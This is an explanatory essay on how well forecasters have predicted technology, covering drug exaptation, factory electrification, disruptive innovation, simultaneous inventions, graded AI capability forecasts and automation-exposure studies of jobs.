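Researchers now use the term for technology as well. In the 1950s, doctors gave tuberculosis patients the drug Marsilid and noticed that it greatly improved their mood. It became the first antidepressant, at a time when few scientists believed a synthetic chemical could treat depression.

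*Measuring exaptation and its impact on innovation, search and problem-solving* (Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio, 2017) measured how common this is by comparing the original uses of 83 new drugs that American regulators approved between 1998 and 2000 with the further uses that a medical database listed by 2013. Two people judged whether each new use was really different from the original, considering the disease and how the drug worked. The study didn't count a use as exaptive if someone had published it before the drug went on sale, which ruled out 26 cases.

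The drugs had 151 original uses and gained 430 new ones, of which 179 (about 42%) were exaptive. The researchers rated about 20 of the new uses as radical, meaning they greatly improved treatment of a disease that doctors had treated poorly or not at all. About 95% of the radical uses were exaptive.

The 42% is a share of the new uses only. Exaptive uses made up 31% of all uses, including the original ones. More than half of the drugs (46 of 83) had no exaptive uses, while one drug had 45, a quarter of all exaptive uses.

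The most extreme drug in the sample was thalidomide, which accounts for seven of the radical uses in the study, about a third. German doctors first prescribed it as a sedative in the 1950s, and its makers withdrew it after it caused severe malformations in babies. In 1964 a doctor named Sheskin gave it to a patient with a painful complication of leprosy, hoping only to help him sleep, and the complication disappeared.

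Someone who predicted that a new drug would treat only the disease it was made for, or similar ones, would therefore have been right about most drugs but missed nearly all of the most valuable later uses. The counts weight every use equally, however many patients it helps, so they don't show how much of medicine depends on surprises.

The study measures how different a new use is, which isn't quite the same as how hard it was to foresee. Andriani and colleagues acknowledge that scientists could have worked out from known physics that radar would be useful in astronomy. Marsilid's new use, however, depended on facts about the brain that nobody knew. So the share of uses that were unforeseeable may be well below 42%. The researchers expect exaptation to matter in other industries too, but they call this speculation.

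Exaptation also doesn't explain where the original inventions come from. *The structure of invention* (2016) points out that engineers designed radar deliberately, rather than arriving at it by randomly varying the radio circuits of the 1930s. Exaptation can still follow deliberate design. In 1945 Percy Spencer, an engineer at the radar manufacturer Raytheon, noticed that a radar component had melted the chocolate bar in his pocket. Two years later the company sold its first microwave oven.

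### Electric motors in factories built for steam

A *complementary invention* is another device, skill or way of organising that a technology needs to produce its benefits, as the laser needed clear glass fibre. *General-purpose technologies*, which are used across most of the economy and prompt further inventions, need these most. The economic historian Paul David studied the best-known example, electricity, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

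Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan had usable light bulbs by 1879, and Edison was selling electricity from power stations a few years later. Factories had electric motors by about 1884. But in 1899 motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery. Steam engines supplied around 80%, according to Devine (1983). The electric share rose to about half around 1920 and 78% in 1929.

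Productivity growth sped up even later. David and Wright (2003) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that American manufacturing output, relative to the labour and capital used, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Productivity therefore rose by more than 60% in that decade, compared with less than 35% over the previous thirty years.

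The way steam factories worked helps explain why electricity took so long to change manufacturing. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* describes a single massive engine that turned a steel shaft running the length of the building. Belts and smaller shafts carried the power to each machine. Owners had to put machines where the shafts could reach them, and often built several floors to keep the shafts short. The main shaft had to turn even if only one machine was in use, and when the engine broke down, everything stopped.

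Many factory owners began by replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor and keeping the shafts. This saved some fuel but did not change how the work was done. The bigger change came when they gave each machine its own small motor, which made the shafts unnecessary. They could then put up lighter single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. With no belts overhead, there was room for cranes and skylights. Workers could also stop one machine without stopping the rest.

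A rough calculation shows why the layout mattered more than the motor. Suppose power is 2% of a factory's costs and wages are 40%. A motor that halves the power bill saves 1% of costs. A better layout that lets each worker produce 20% more saves almost 7%, because wages per item fall by a sixth. The real shares varied by industry, but the saving on power could never exceed the power bill.

Few owners would demolish a sound building to get a better layout. Rosenberg notes that the early users were mainly new industries building their first factories, while older industries waited for their buildings to wear out. But aluminium producers, for example, adopted electricity almost at once because they needed the current itself and had no steam-driven process to replace.

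A forecaster in 1885 could have correctly predicted that electricity would cut a factory's fuel bill and still missed its larger effect. Another could have foreseen the modern factory but expected it by 1895. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, calls the second mistake "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness that comes with age, because the forecaster sees the distant future clearly but not the obstacles just ahead. This is an error of timing, so David's theory explains why changes arrive later than expected better than it explains why forecasters get the direction of change wrong.

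David used electricity to explain why, as the economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987, you could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". He thought computers also needed new skills and new ways of organising work, and that productivity might recover strongly once people had developed them. American productivity growth did rise from about 1.5% a year to nearly 3% for roughly a decade after 1995, but then fell back. In David (1989), a longer version of the argument, he had already conceded that the analogy between computers and electricity would have many limitations if taken very literally.

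The theory's main weakness is that people can use it to excuse almost any disappointment. If a technology hasn't paid off after twenty years, it may still lack complementary inventions, or it may not be very useful. David acknowledges that people also invest in dead ends. To tell these cases apart in advance, a forecaster would have to name the missing invention and explain what it would change. An engineer in 1900 could have done that for the small electric motor.

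### Christensen's worse products

Established companies have more money and experience than newcomers, and they talk to their customers constantly. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) that this close contact with customers can lead companies to miss a change that ruins them. He called such a change a *disruptive innovation*, a much narrower term than "disruption" in the general sense.

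In Christensen's sense, a disruptive product starts out worse on the measure that existing customers care about most. It succeeds first with other people, because it is cheaper, smaller or easier to use. These early buyers may be customers at the low end of the market, who don't need the established product's full performance, or people in a new market, who previously bought nothing of the kind. The product then improves until it is good enough for the established companies' main customers.

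His main example was the computer disk drive. In 1981 the makers of minicomputers, machines about the size of a cabinet, used drives with 8-inch disks. Newcomers were selling a 5.25-inch drive. Christensen compared the two:

| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 megabytes | 10 megabytes |
| Time to find data | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
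| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |
| Price | $3,000 | $2,000 |

Minicomputer makers wanted capacity, speed and a low cost per megabyte, and the small drive was worse on all three. The makers of the new desktop computers needed a drive that was small and cheap to buy, so they accepted these weaknesses.

Minicomputer makers could still switch to the small drive later because drives improved faster than customers' needs grew. Suppose the capacity customers need grows by 25% a year while the capacity of both kinds of drive grows by 50%. The small drive starts with a sixth of what customers need, but that fraction grows by a factor of 1.5 ÷ 1.25, or 1.2, each year, so the drive holds enough after about ten years. The 8-inch drive still holds six times as much, but most customers no longer have a reason to pay for the extra capacity.

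The same thing happened with the next size. Seagate, which had pioneered 5.25-inch drives, developed 3.5-inch ones in the mid-1980s but shelved them because its main customers weren't interested. Conner Peripherals, a newcomer, sold 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers. Christensen reported that of the 17 firms in the industry in 1976, all but IBM had failed or been acquired by 1995. Seagate recovered, however, and bought Conner in 1996.

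Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015). They took 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had used as examples in two books, and asked experts on each industry whether four conditions held:

- The established firms were steadily improving their products.
- Those improvements went beyond what customers needed.
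- The established firms were able to respond to the newcomer but failed to do so.
- They did badly as a result.

All four conditions held in only 7 of the 77 cases, or 9%, which is a poor result for a theory tested on examples chosen to support it. Each condition could still have held in most cases. If each one held in 55% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in about 9%. Like the forecast about law firms and contracts, the theory makes several claims at once, so it can be wrong overall even when most of them are right.

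Christensen, Raynor and Rory McDonald defended the theory the same year in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* They complained that people used the term for any newcomer that shook up an industry. In their view, Uber didn't qualify because it had started neither at the low end of the market nor in a new one. They also said the theory had never explained every business success and that researchers were still refining it.

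The complaint about misuse is fair, but it doesn't apply to King and Baatartogtokh, whose cases came from Christensen's own books. His record as a forecaster also raises doubts about the theory. In 2007 he said the theory predicted that the iPhone would fail, because Apple was trying to sell a better phone to the customers of established phone makers. He and his co-authors later argued that the iPhone had been disruptive after all, because it disrupted the laptop.

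Christensen was right that an inferior product can beat a better one, and forecasters who compare products only on the performance today's customers want will miss such cases. But most inferior products stay inferior, and the theory does little to identify the few that won't. To use it in 1981, an investor needed to know that small drives would improve quickly, an engineering forecast that trends can support, and that millions of people would want a desktop computer, which was a forecast of adoption.

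### Inventions that several people made at once

People often make the same invention independently at about the same time, which would be rare if inventions were as unpredictable as Popper's argument might suggest. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), Ogburn and the sociologist Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries made independently by two or more people. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876.

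Ogburn and Thomas argued that inventors combine parts that already exist. Once people have boats and steam engines, somebody is likely to put an engine in a boat. If one inventor dies young, another can combine the same parts. An observer who knows the parts and sees strong demand for the result therefore has a reasonable chance of predicting the invention.

But a list of repeated inventions doesn't include those that only one person made or the possible ones that nobody made. The repeated ones also aren't always the same thing. Bell's and Gray's designs, for example, differed. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in the 1960s that chance alone could produce many repeats. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, 368 apples have no man reaching for them, another 368 have one, 184 have two and 61 have three. More than a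 third of the apples stay on the tree despite the many repeats.

The sociologist Robert Merton's larger collection lets us check this model. It contains 264 repeated discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four and 17 had five or more. If the number of discoverers follows the pattern of the apples (a Poisson distribution) with an average of μ, the ratio of doubles to triples is:

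(μ² / 2) ÷ (μ³ / 6) = 3 / μ

The observed ratio is 179 ÷ 51, or about 3.5, so μ is about 0.85. The share of possible discoveries that nobody makes would then be e^(−0.85), or about 43%. The same formula predicts about 11 discoveries with four discoverers and 2 with five or more, but Merton found 17 of each. The excess could mean that some discoveries are much more likely to be made than others because all the parts are in place and many people are looking. It could also mean that historians search harder for other discoverers when a discovery is famous. In either case, the repeats are good evidence that some inventions are predictable, but not that all of them are inevitable.

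Even when the parts exist, an invention also needs somebody to work on the problem. Rosenberg, in *The Direction of Technological Change*, writes that developed countries solve only a small fraction of the problems they could solve, because somebody has to formulate a problem and pursue it. People had wheels and suitcases long before Bernard Sadow patented a suitcase on wheels in 1972.

Even a ripe invention can have an unexpected use. Bell's patent described the telephone as an improvement in telegraphy, and people at first thought of it mainly as a way for businesses to exchange specific messages. This fits Wise's finding that forecasters predict the effects of inventions less well than the inventions themselves.

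The laser was also ready to be invented. Townes and Arthur Schawlow described how to build one in 1958, a student named Gordon Gould had sketched his own version the year before, and another laboratory built the first working laser in 1960. A well-informed physicist in 1958 could have predicted its arrival to within a few years. But its builders joked that it was a solution looking for a problem, because its uses were not yet clear.

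## Forecasts of AI progress, checked against results

Writers on advanced AI in the 2010s had firm ideas about what a very capable machine would do to the world but disagreed about how anyone would build one. The laser's builders had been in nearly the opposite position.

### Routes people expected

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed five routes to intelligence beyond the human level: AI, whole brain emulation (scanning a human brain and running a working copy on a computer), biological enhancement such as genetic selection, devices that connect brains to computers, and better networks of people. He didn't expect emulation to succeed within the next fifteen years or so, because scientists still lacked several of the tools. But he thought AI might need only the right insight, and that it was conceivable, though unlikely, that somebody would soon program one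 on an ordinary personal computer.

Bostrom has been right about emulation so far, but companies now train their AI models on many thousands of specialised chips. Elsewhere in the book he describes an "oracle", a machine that takes questions in ordinary language and answers in text. Chatbots fit that description, but they are fallible products that schoolchildren use for homework, whereas Bostrom was discussing a way to control a superintelligence.

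The economist Robin Hanson expected human-level AI to come first from brain emulation. *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by copies of human brains, which he thought likely within about a century. He had asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had moved towards human ability in the past twenty years, and the typical answer was 5–10% of the way. At that rate, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years in total.

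This looks like a direction error, although the century Hanson allowed for his forecast has about ninety years left. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram isn't a working copy. Since the book came out, language models have gone from writing barely coherent paragraphs to solving olympiad mathematics problems.

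In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked 170 AI experts and enthusiasts which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. Respondents could choose several. About 48% chose cognitive science, 40% neural networks, 37% faster hardware, 36% large datasets and 29% brain emulation. The approach that succeeded combined neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets. More than a third of respondents chose each of these, but more chose cognitive science.

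Experts did even worse at predicting dates. In 2014, Stuart Armstrong, who also organised the scoring of Kurzweil, reviewed five famous AI predictions with Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The oldest was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers hoped that ten scientists could make significant progress on language and abstract concepts in one summer. Another was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 argument that programs following explicit rules would stall on tasks people do by intuition, which was largely right about the programs of his day. In earlier work, Armstrong and Sotala had collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'.

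### Predicting the next word

The main route turned out to be a narrower task than anything on Bostrom's list. A *language model* reads a piece of text and gives a probability to every possible next word (or part of a word). During training, a computer compares these probabilities with the word that actually follows and adjusts the model slightly, so that the right word would have scored higher. The penalty for each word is:

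−log₂(p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the right word. A word at 1 in 2 costs one bit, and a word at 1 in 1,024 costs ten.

To reduce the average penalty, a model has to learn grammar, then facts, and eventually some reasoning. For example, the best way to predict what follows "17 × 24 =" on thousands of web pages is to multiply. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so a model can train on trillions of words from the internet.

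Researchers discovered how far this would go mostly by trying it. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units learned to track whether a review was positive, although nobody had trained it to do so. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, found that the average penalty was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computing used in training. Ten times the computing cut the penalty by only about 11%, but GPT-3, which OpenAI published the same year, could do many new tasks after seeing a few examples.

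Companies then trained these models to follow instructions, which led to ChatGPT in November 2022. From 2024 they added long training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Many researchers in 2016 were therefore partly right to expect AI to progress mainly through trial and error, though they had expected it to happen in games and simulated worlds.

Several people had anticipated parts of this. In 1951, Claude Shannon measured how well people could guess the next letter of English text. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1998 that a lack of computing power was holding AI back, and that cheap machines would match the brain in the 2020s. In 2006, Marcus Hutter launched a prize for compressing a sample of Wikipedia, because he thought that compressing text well requires intelligence. Compression and prediction are mathematically almost the same task, since an ideal compressor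 uses −log₂(p) bits for a symbol it predicts with probability p.

AI progress became easier to forecast once GPT-3 existed. In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published a scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like", which described widespread chatbots, training runs costing $100 million and American restrictions on chip exports. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet. Second Thoughts quotes one of his later scenario's authors, who has accepted that AI propaganda hasn't been as effective as feared.

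### The tournament of 2022

By then researchers were also running contests with precise questions. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes one from 2018–19, in which forecasters made 2,700 predictions on 100 questions about AI. Their average Brier score was 0.146 on the questions that had resolved. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who was 82% sure of every answer would score about the same (0.82 × 0.18 ≈ 0.148). But many questions had not yet resolved, and those that resolve early may be easier.

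Forecasters did much worse when AI suddenly improved. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score AI would achieve a year later on MATH, a benchmark of problems from secondary-school maths competitions. The central forecast was about 13%, and the actual score was about 50%.

The largest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. FRI recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Most of the superforecasters had earned that title in geopolitical tournaments, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred:

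| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. They weren't independent, because one better language model can raise all four results. But both groups' forecasts still made the full set very unlikely, since the chance of all four can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

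The participants were given the right benchmarks but underestimated how fast progress would be. One likely cause is that they expected companies to spend far less. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6–11% a year and experts by 6–20%. Epoch AI expected 34–91%. Over three years, growth of 11% a year increases spending by 37%, while growth of 91% a year makes it seven times as large.

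The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were closer on AI and further off on climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

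Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. The tournament results support this claim for benchmarks, but they don't show that forecasters underestimate technology in general.

FRI also compared the participants with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still didn't beat the trend rule. Forecasters who learned in geopolitics, where the safest guess is often that little will change, may have expected too little change in AI benchmarks.

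FRI hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose estimates of long-term danger to trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term danger, so the tournament gives little reason to prefer either the worried or the unworried participants. One of the next questions to resolve is whether Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

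### The survey of 2025

Forecasters who followed AI closely did better over one year. AI Digest (2025) collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
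| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

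The benchmark forecasts were fairly good and erred in both directions. The two clear underestimates were for Cybench and OSWorld. Part of the Cybench error came from the survey materials, which gave too low a starting score because AI Digest didn't know that the American AI safety institute had already measured 45%. Respondents expected a 27-point gain, which would bring the forecast to 72% from that starting point and halve the error.

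Flaws in the benchmark may also partly explain the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems in February 2026 and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that solved everything else would score 84%, so a model that hadn't seen the answers probably couldn't have reached the median forecast of 88%.

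During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a model that it said scored about 24% on FrontierMath. The announcement moved the median forecast from about 30% below the eventual result to about 10% above it.

Some respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure contained the result. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained the result, which is excellent calibration. But all the respondents were forecasting the same five outcomes, so this is much weaker evidence than hundreds of separate forecasts would be. On revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the result.

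Nearly half of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. AI Digest had given respondents $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have led to about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times, so respondents still underestimated how quickly customers would pay for AI. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

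Forecasts about AI's dangers had a mixed record. Respondents correctly thought it more likely than not that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting on their own. They gave only a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but Epoch counts that increase as having happened. AI Digest had said in mid-2025 that it couldn't settle this question because OpenAI had rewritten its rating system.

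AI Digest found most of its respondents through its newsletter and its posts on X. Of the 73% who said they had some experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The respondents were people already enthusiastic or worried about AI, and a different group would probably have forecast slower progress.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) notes that the benchmark results would "naively" suggest that the group's 2030 date for human-level AI is on track. But respondents who expected it later forecast the benchmarks just as well. People who agree about next year's scores can still disagree about what the scores imply, and their dates for human-level AI can differ by decades.

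### Cotra's scores

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the survey and reviewed her own answers. She had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and underestimated revenue, which she expected to reach about $17 billion. She noted that this was the opposite of the usual view, which is that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be.

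Her forecasts for the end of 2026 include a score of 169 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which had already reached 167 by September. She may have been too cautious about mathematics, where she thought AI would probably still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper worthy of a top journal. In November, thezvi reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Even if the proof stands, work with a human partner might not count as "from scratch", but few people expected AI to come close to this result in 2026.

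### Grading "AI 2027"

A scenario can be wrong in more ways than a benchmark forecast because it describes what happens. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far exceeds human ability. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median date had moved to 2028 by then. The authors kept 2027 because he still thought it was the most likely year.

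AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the speed of real progress with the scenario's. If progress that the scenario expected in six months took a year, the pace was 50% of the prediction. The authors first estimated the overall pace for 2025 at about 65%, and later at nearer 75%. They averaged across categories because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Weighting every prediction equally would have given an initial mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

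The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The scenario correctly predicted that general assistants, the kind that order dinner or sort out a budget, would struggle to find regular users while coding agents began to change programmers' work. One coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025. But the scenario overestimated the leading company's lead over its rivals, predicting 3 to 9 months. Its authors later estimated the real lead at 0 to 2 months.

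This is evidence of foresight, but the forecasts covered only the next few months and the authors graded them themselves. They also concede that their description of how companies train models was already true when they published it.

Their dates for the larger events have moved a lot. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in January 2025, 2028 in February and the end of 2029 in August, according to the AI Futures Project. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. On November 10, 2026, after METR's report from inside Anthropic, the project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". thezvi puts the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

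Updating a forecast on new evidence is good practice, and AGI, automated coding and an intelligence explosion are different milestones. But dates that moved back by about two years and then forward again within two years should come with a wide margin of error.

### Yearly predictions

The longest series of graded AI forecasts comes from the State of AI Report, an annual review that makes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next. Of the 69 predictions graded since 2018, 48% were full hits (33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses). Of the latest ten, graded in 2026, only 2 were hits, 5 were partial hits and 3 were misses.

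The publishers label each prediction by subject. Of the 18 labelled "research", 10 were hits (56%), compared with 23 of the other 51 (45%), which covered subjects such as business, politics and the media. The gap is in the same direction as Wise's finding about inventions and their effects, but with so few predictions it could easily be due to chance.

Some of the failed predictions were about how AI would be used. The 2025 edition predicted that a video game generated by AI in real time would become the most-watched title on the streaming site Twitch, and that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents. Neither happened in time. In 2018 the publishers predicted that within a year, access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. Chips did become central to that conflict,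 but several years later.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" forecast AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, two as open and two as too early to judge. The eighth, that openly available models would fade, was a clear miss that got the direction of change wrong.

### Surveys of experts

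Most expert forecasts of human-level AI can't be checked yet, but some of the smaller predictions made alongside them can. In a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent expected AI to be able to write a high-school essay by 2026. ChatGPT could do so by the end of 2022, so this was another case in which experts correctly predicted a development but expected it too late.

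*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that between Grace's 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The median forecast for when machines could fully automate every occupation moved 48 years earlier, to 2116.

Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap between these dates is hard to explain. The second milestone may take longer to reach in practice, but the gap seems far too long. More likely, people give very different answers when the wording of a question makes them think of whole jobs, which would mean that the group doesn't have a precise date in mind.

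The choice of respondents matters about as much. In June 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave median AGI arrival dates of 2050 for its expert panel and 2047 for superforecasters, using a demanding definition of AGI and assuming it arrives before 2100. AI Digest's respondents, mostly its own followers, gave a median of 2030 for a similar milestone.

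### What a named benchmark can't test

Tournaments and surveys are good at measuring errors about the speed of progress, because the organisers choose the outcome and participants predict a number or date. They are much worse at finding errors about its direction. Google DeepMind reached silver-medal level at the 2024 mathematics olympiad largely with systems that wrote proofs in a formal computer language. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold level with language models that wrote proofs in ordinary English. Someone who had expected the formal approach to reach gold in 2025 would still have received full credit in the tournament.

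The measure can also change before the deadline. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones but became a study of the records, because new versions of benchmarks didn't always keep the same scale and testers changed their methods. OSWorld's maintainers altered most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the year that AI Digest's respondents were forecasting. OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk ratings in April 2025, so a question about it had no answer.

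Topics that a survey leaves out are even harder to check. None of AI Digest's eleven questions was about which products would bring in the revenue, so the survey can't show whether anyone expected coding agents to matter so much. The Forecasting Research Institute now partly addresses this problem with its expert panel, LEAP. According to its post *Introducing LEAP*, the institute asks the panel some questions with free-text answers, such as what AI still can't do, and turns the most common replies into forecasting questions for the next round.

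This brings in ideas that the organisers hadn't thought of, but only if some of the panel already have them, and a reply that only one person gives is unlikely to become a question. About a third of respondents in Müller and Bostrom's survey said that human-level AI might depend on methods that were still completely unknown, an answer that no tournament could have turned into a question with a date.

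## Work: which jobs AI was expected to change first, and which it has changed

Most people want to know whose job AI will change, which forecasts of test scores don't cover. Economists study this by estimating an occupation's *exposure*, which is how much of its work a technology could do or speed up.

A typical exposure study starts from O\*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks and skills of about 900 occupations. Researchers rate how well the technology could handle each task, then combine the ratings into a score for each occupation. In 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a language model could halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which four score 1, two score 0.5 and four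 score 0, its exposure is 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5.

These scores measure what the technology can do. An occupation with high exposure may still keep all its workers, either because employers don't adopt the technology or because they use it to produce more.

### Frey and Osborne's 47%

The most famous study of this kind is *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation.

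Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they first picked the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They labelled an occupation 1 if computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They then chose three kinds of work they expected to remain difficult for machines: creativity; social intelligence, such as persuading people or caring for them; and perception and manipulation, such as handling irregular objects in a cluttered home. Nine O\*NET scores, including those for originality, negotiation and finger dexterity, roughly measure how much an occupation involves these kinds of work.

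A statistical model (a Gaussian process classifier) learned from the 70 examples how the nine scores related to the labels. It then gave each of 702 occupations a number f, with similar numbers for occupations that had similar scores, and converted f into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives 50%, and an f of 1.3 gives about 79%, the figure for truck drivers.

| Occupation | Label given by hand | Model's probability |
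|---|---|---|
| Physicians and surgeons | 0 | 0.4% |
| Software developers (applications) | none | 4.2% |
| Computer programmers | none | 48% |
| Heavy truck drivers | none | 79% |
| Construction labourers | none | 88% |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 1 | 89% |
| Waiters and waitresses | 0 | 94% |
| Telemarketers | none | 99% |

Frey and Osborne counted every occupation above 70% as high risk. Those occupations employed 47% of the workers in the study, or about 65 million people.

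They tested the model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the automatable one higher about 89% of the time. But this only shows that the researchers' opinions were consistent, since nobody yet knew which jobs computers would take over. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* objects that choosing occupations everyone agrees on doesn't remove bias, because everyone can be wrong in the same way. The model also sometimes contradicted the labels, most strikingly for waiters.

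The 47% was not a forecast of job losses. Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they left out wages, regulation and public resistance. But they also called their probabilities a rough timeline and said a first wave was likely to replace most transport workers and the bulk of office workers, which gave readers some reason to take the figure as a forecast.

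Estimates of how many jobs are at risk depend heavily on the method used. In 2016 Melanie Arntz and colleagues looked at the tasks individual workers said they did, rather than at whole occupations, and estimated that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

### What they conceded after ChatGPT

Ten years later, Frey and Osborne asked in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* whether they had underestimated automation. They conceded that AI had made considerable progress on two of the three bottlenecks. Chatbots could now handle many social tasks that don't require meeting in person, so any task people can do remotely might be open to automation. AI could also do creative work that recombines existing ideas, such as writing another Batman plot.

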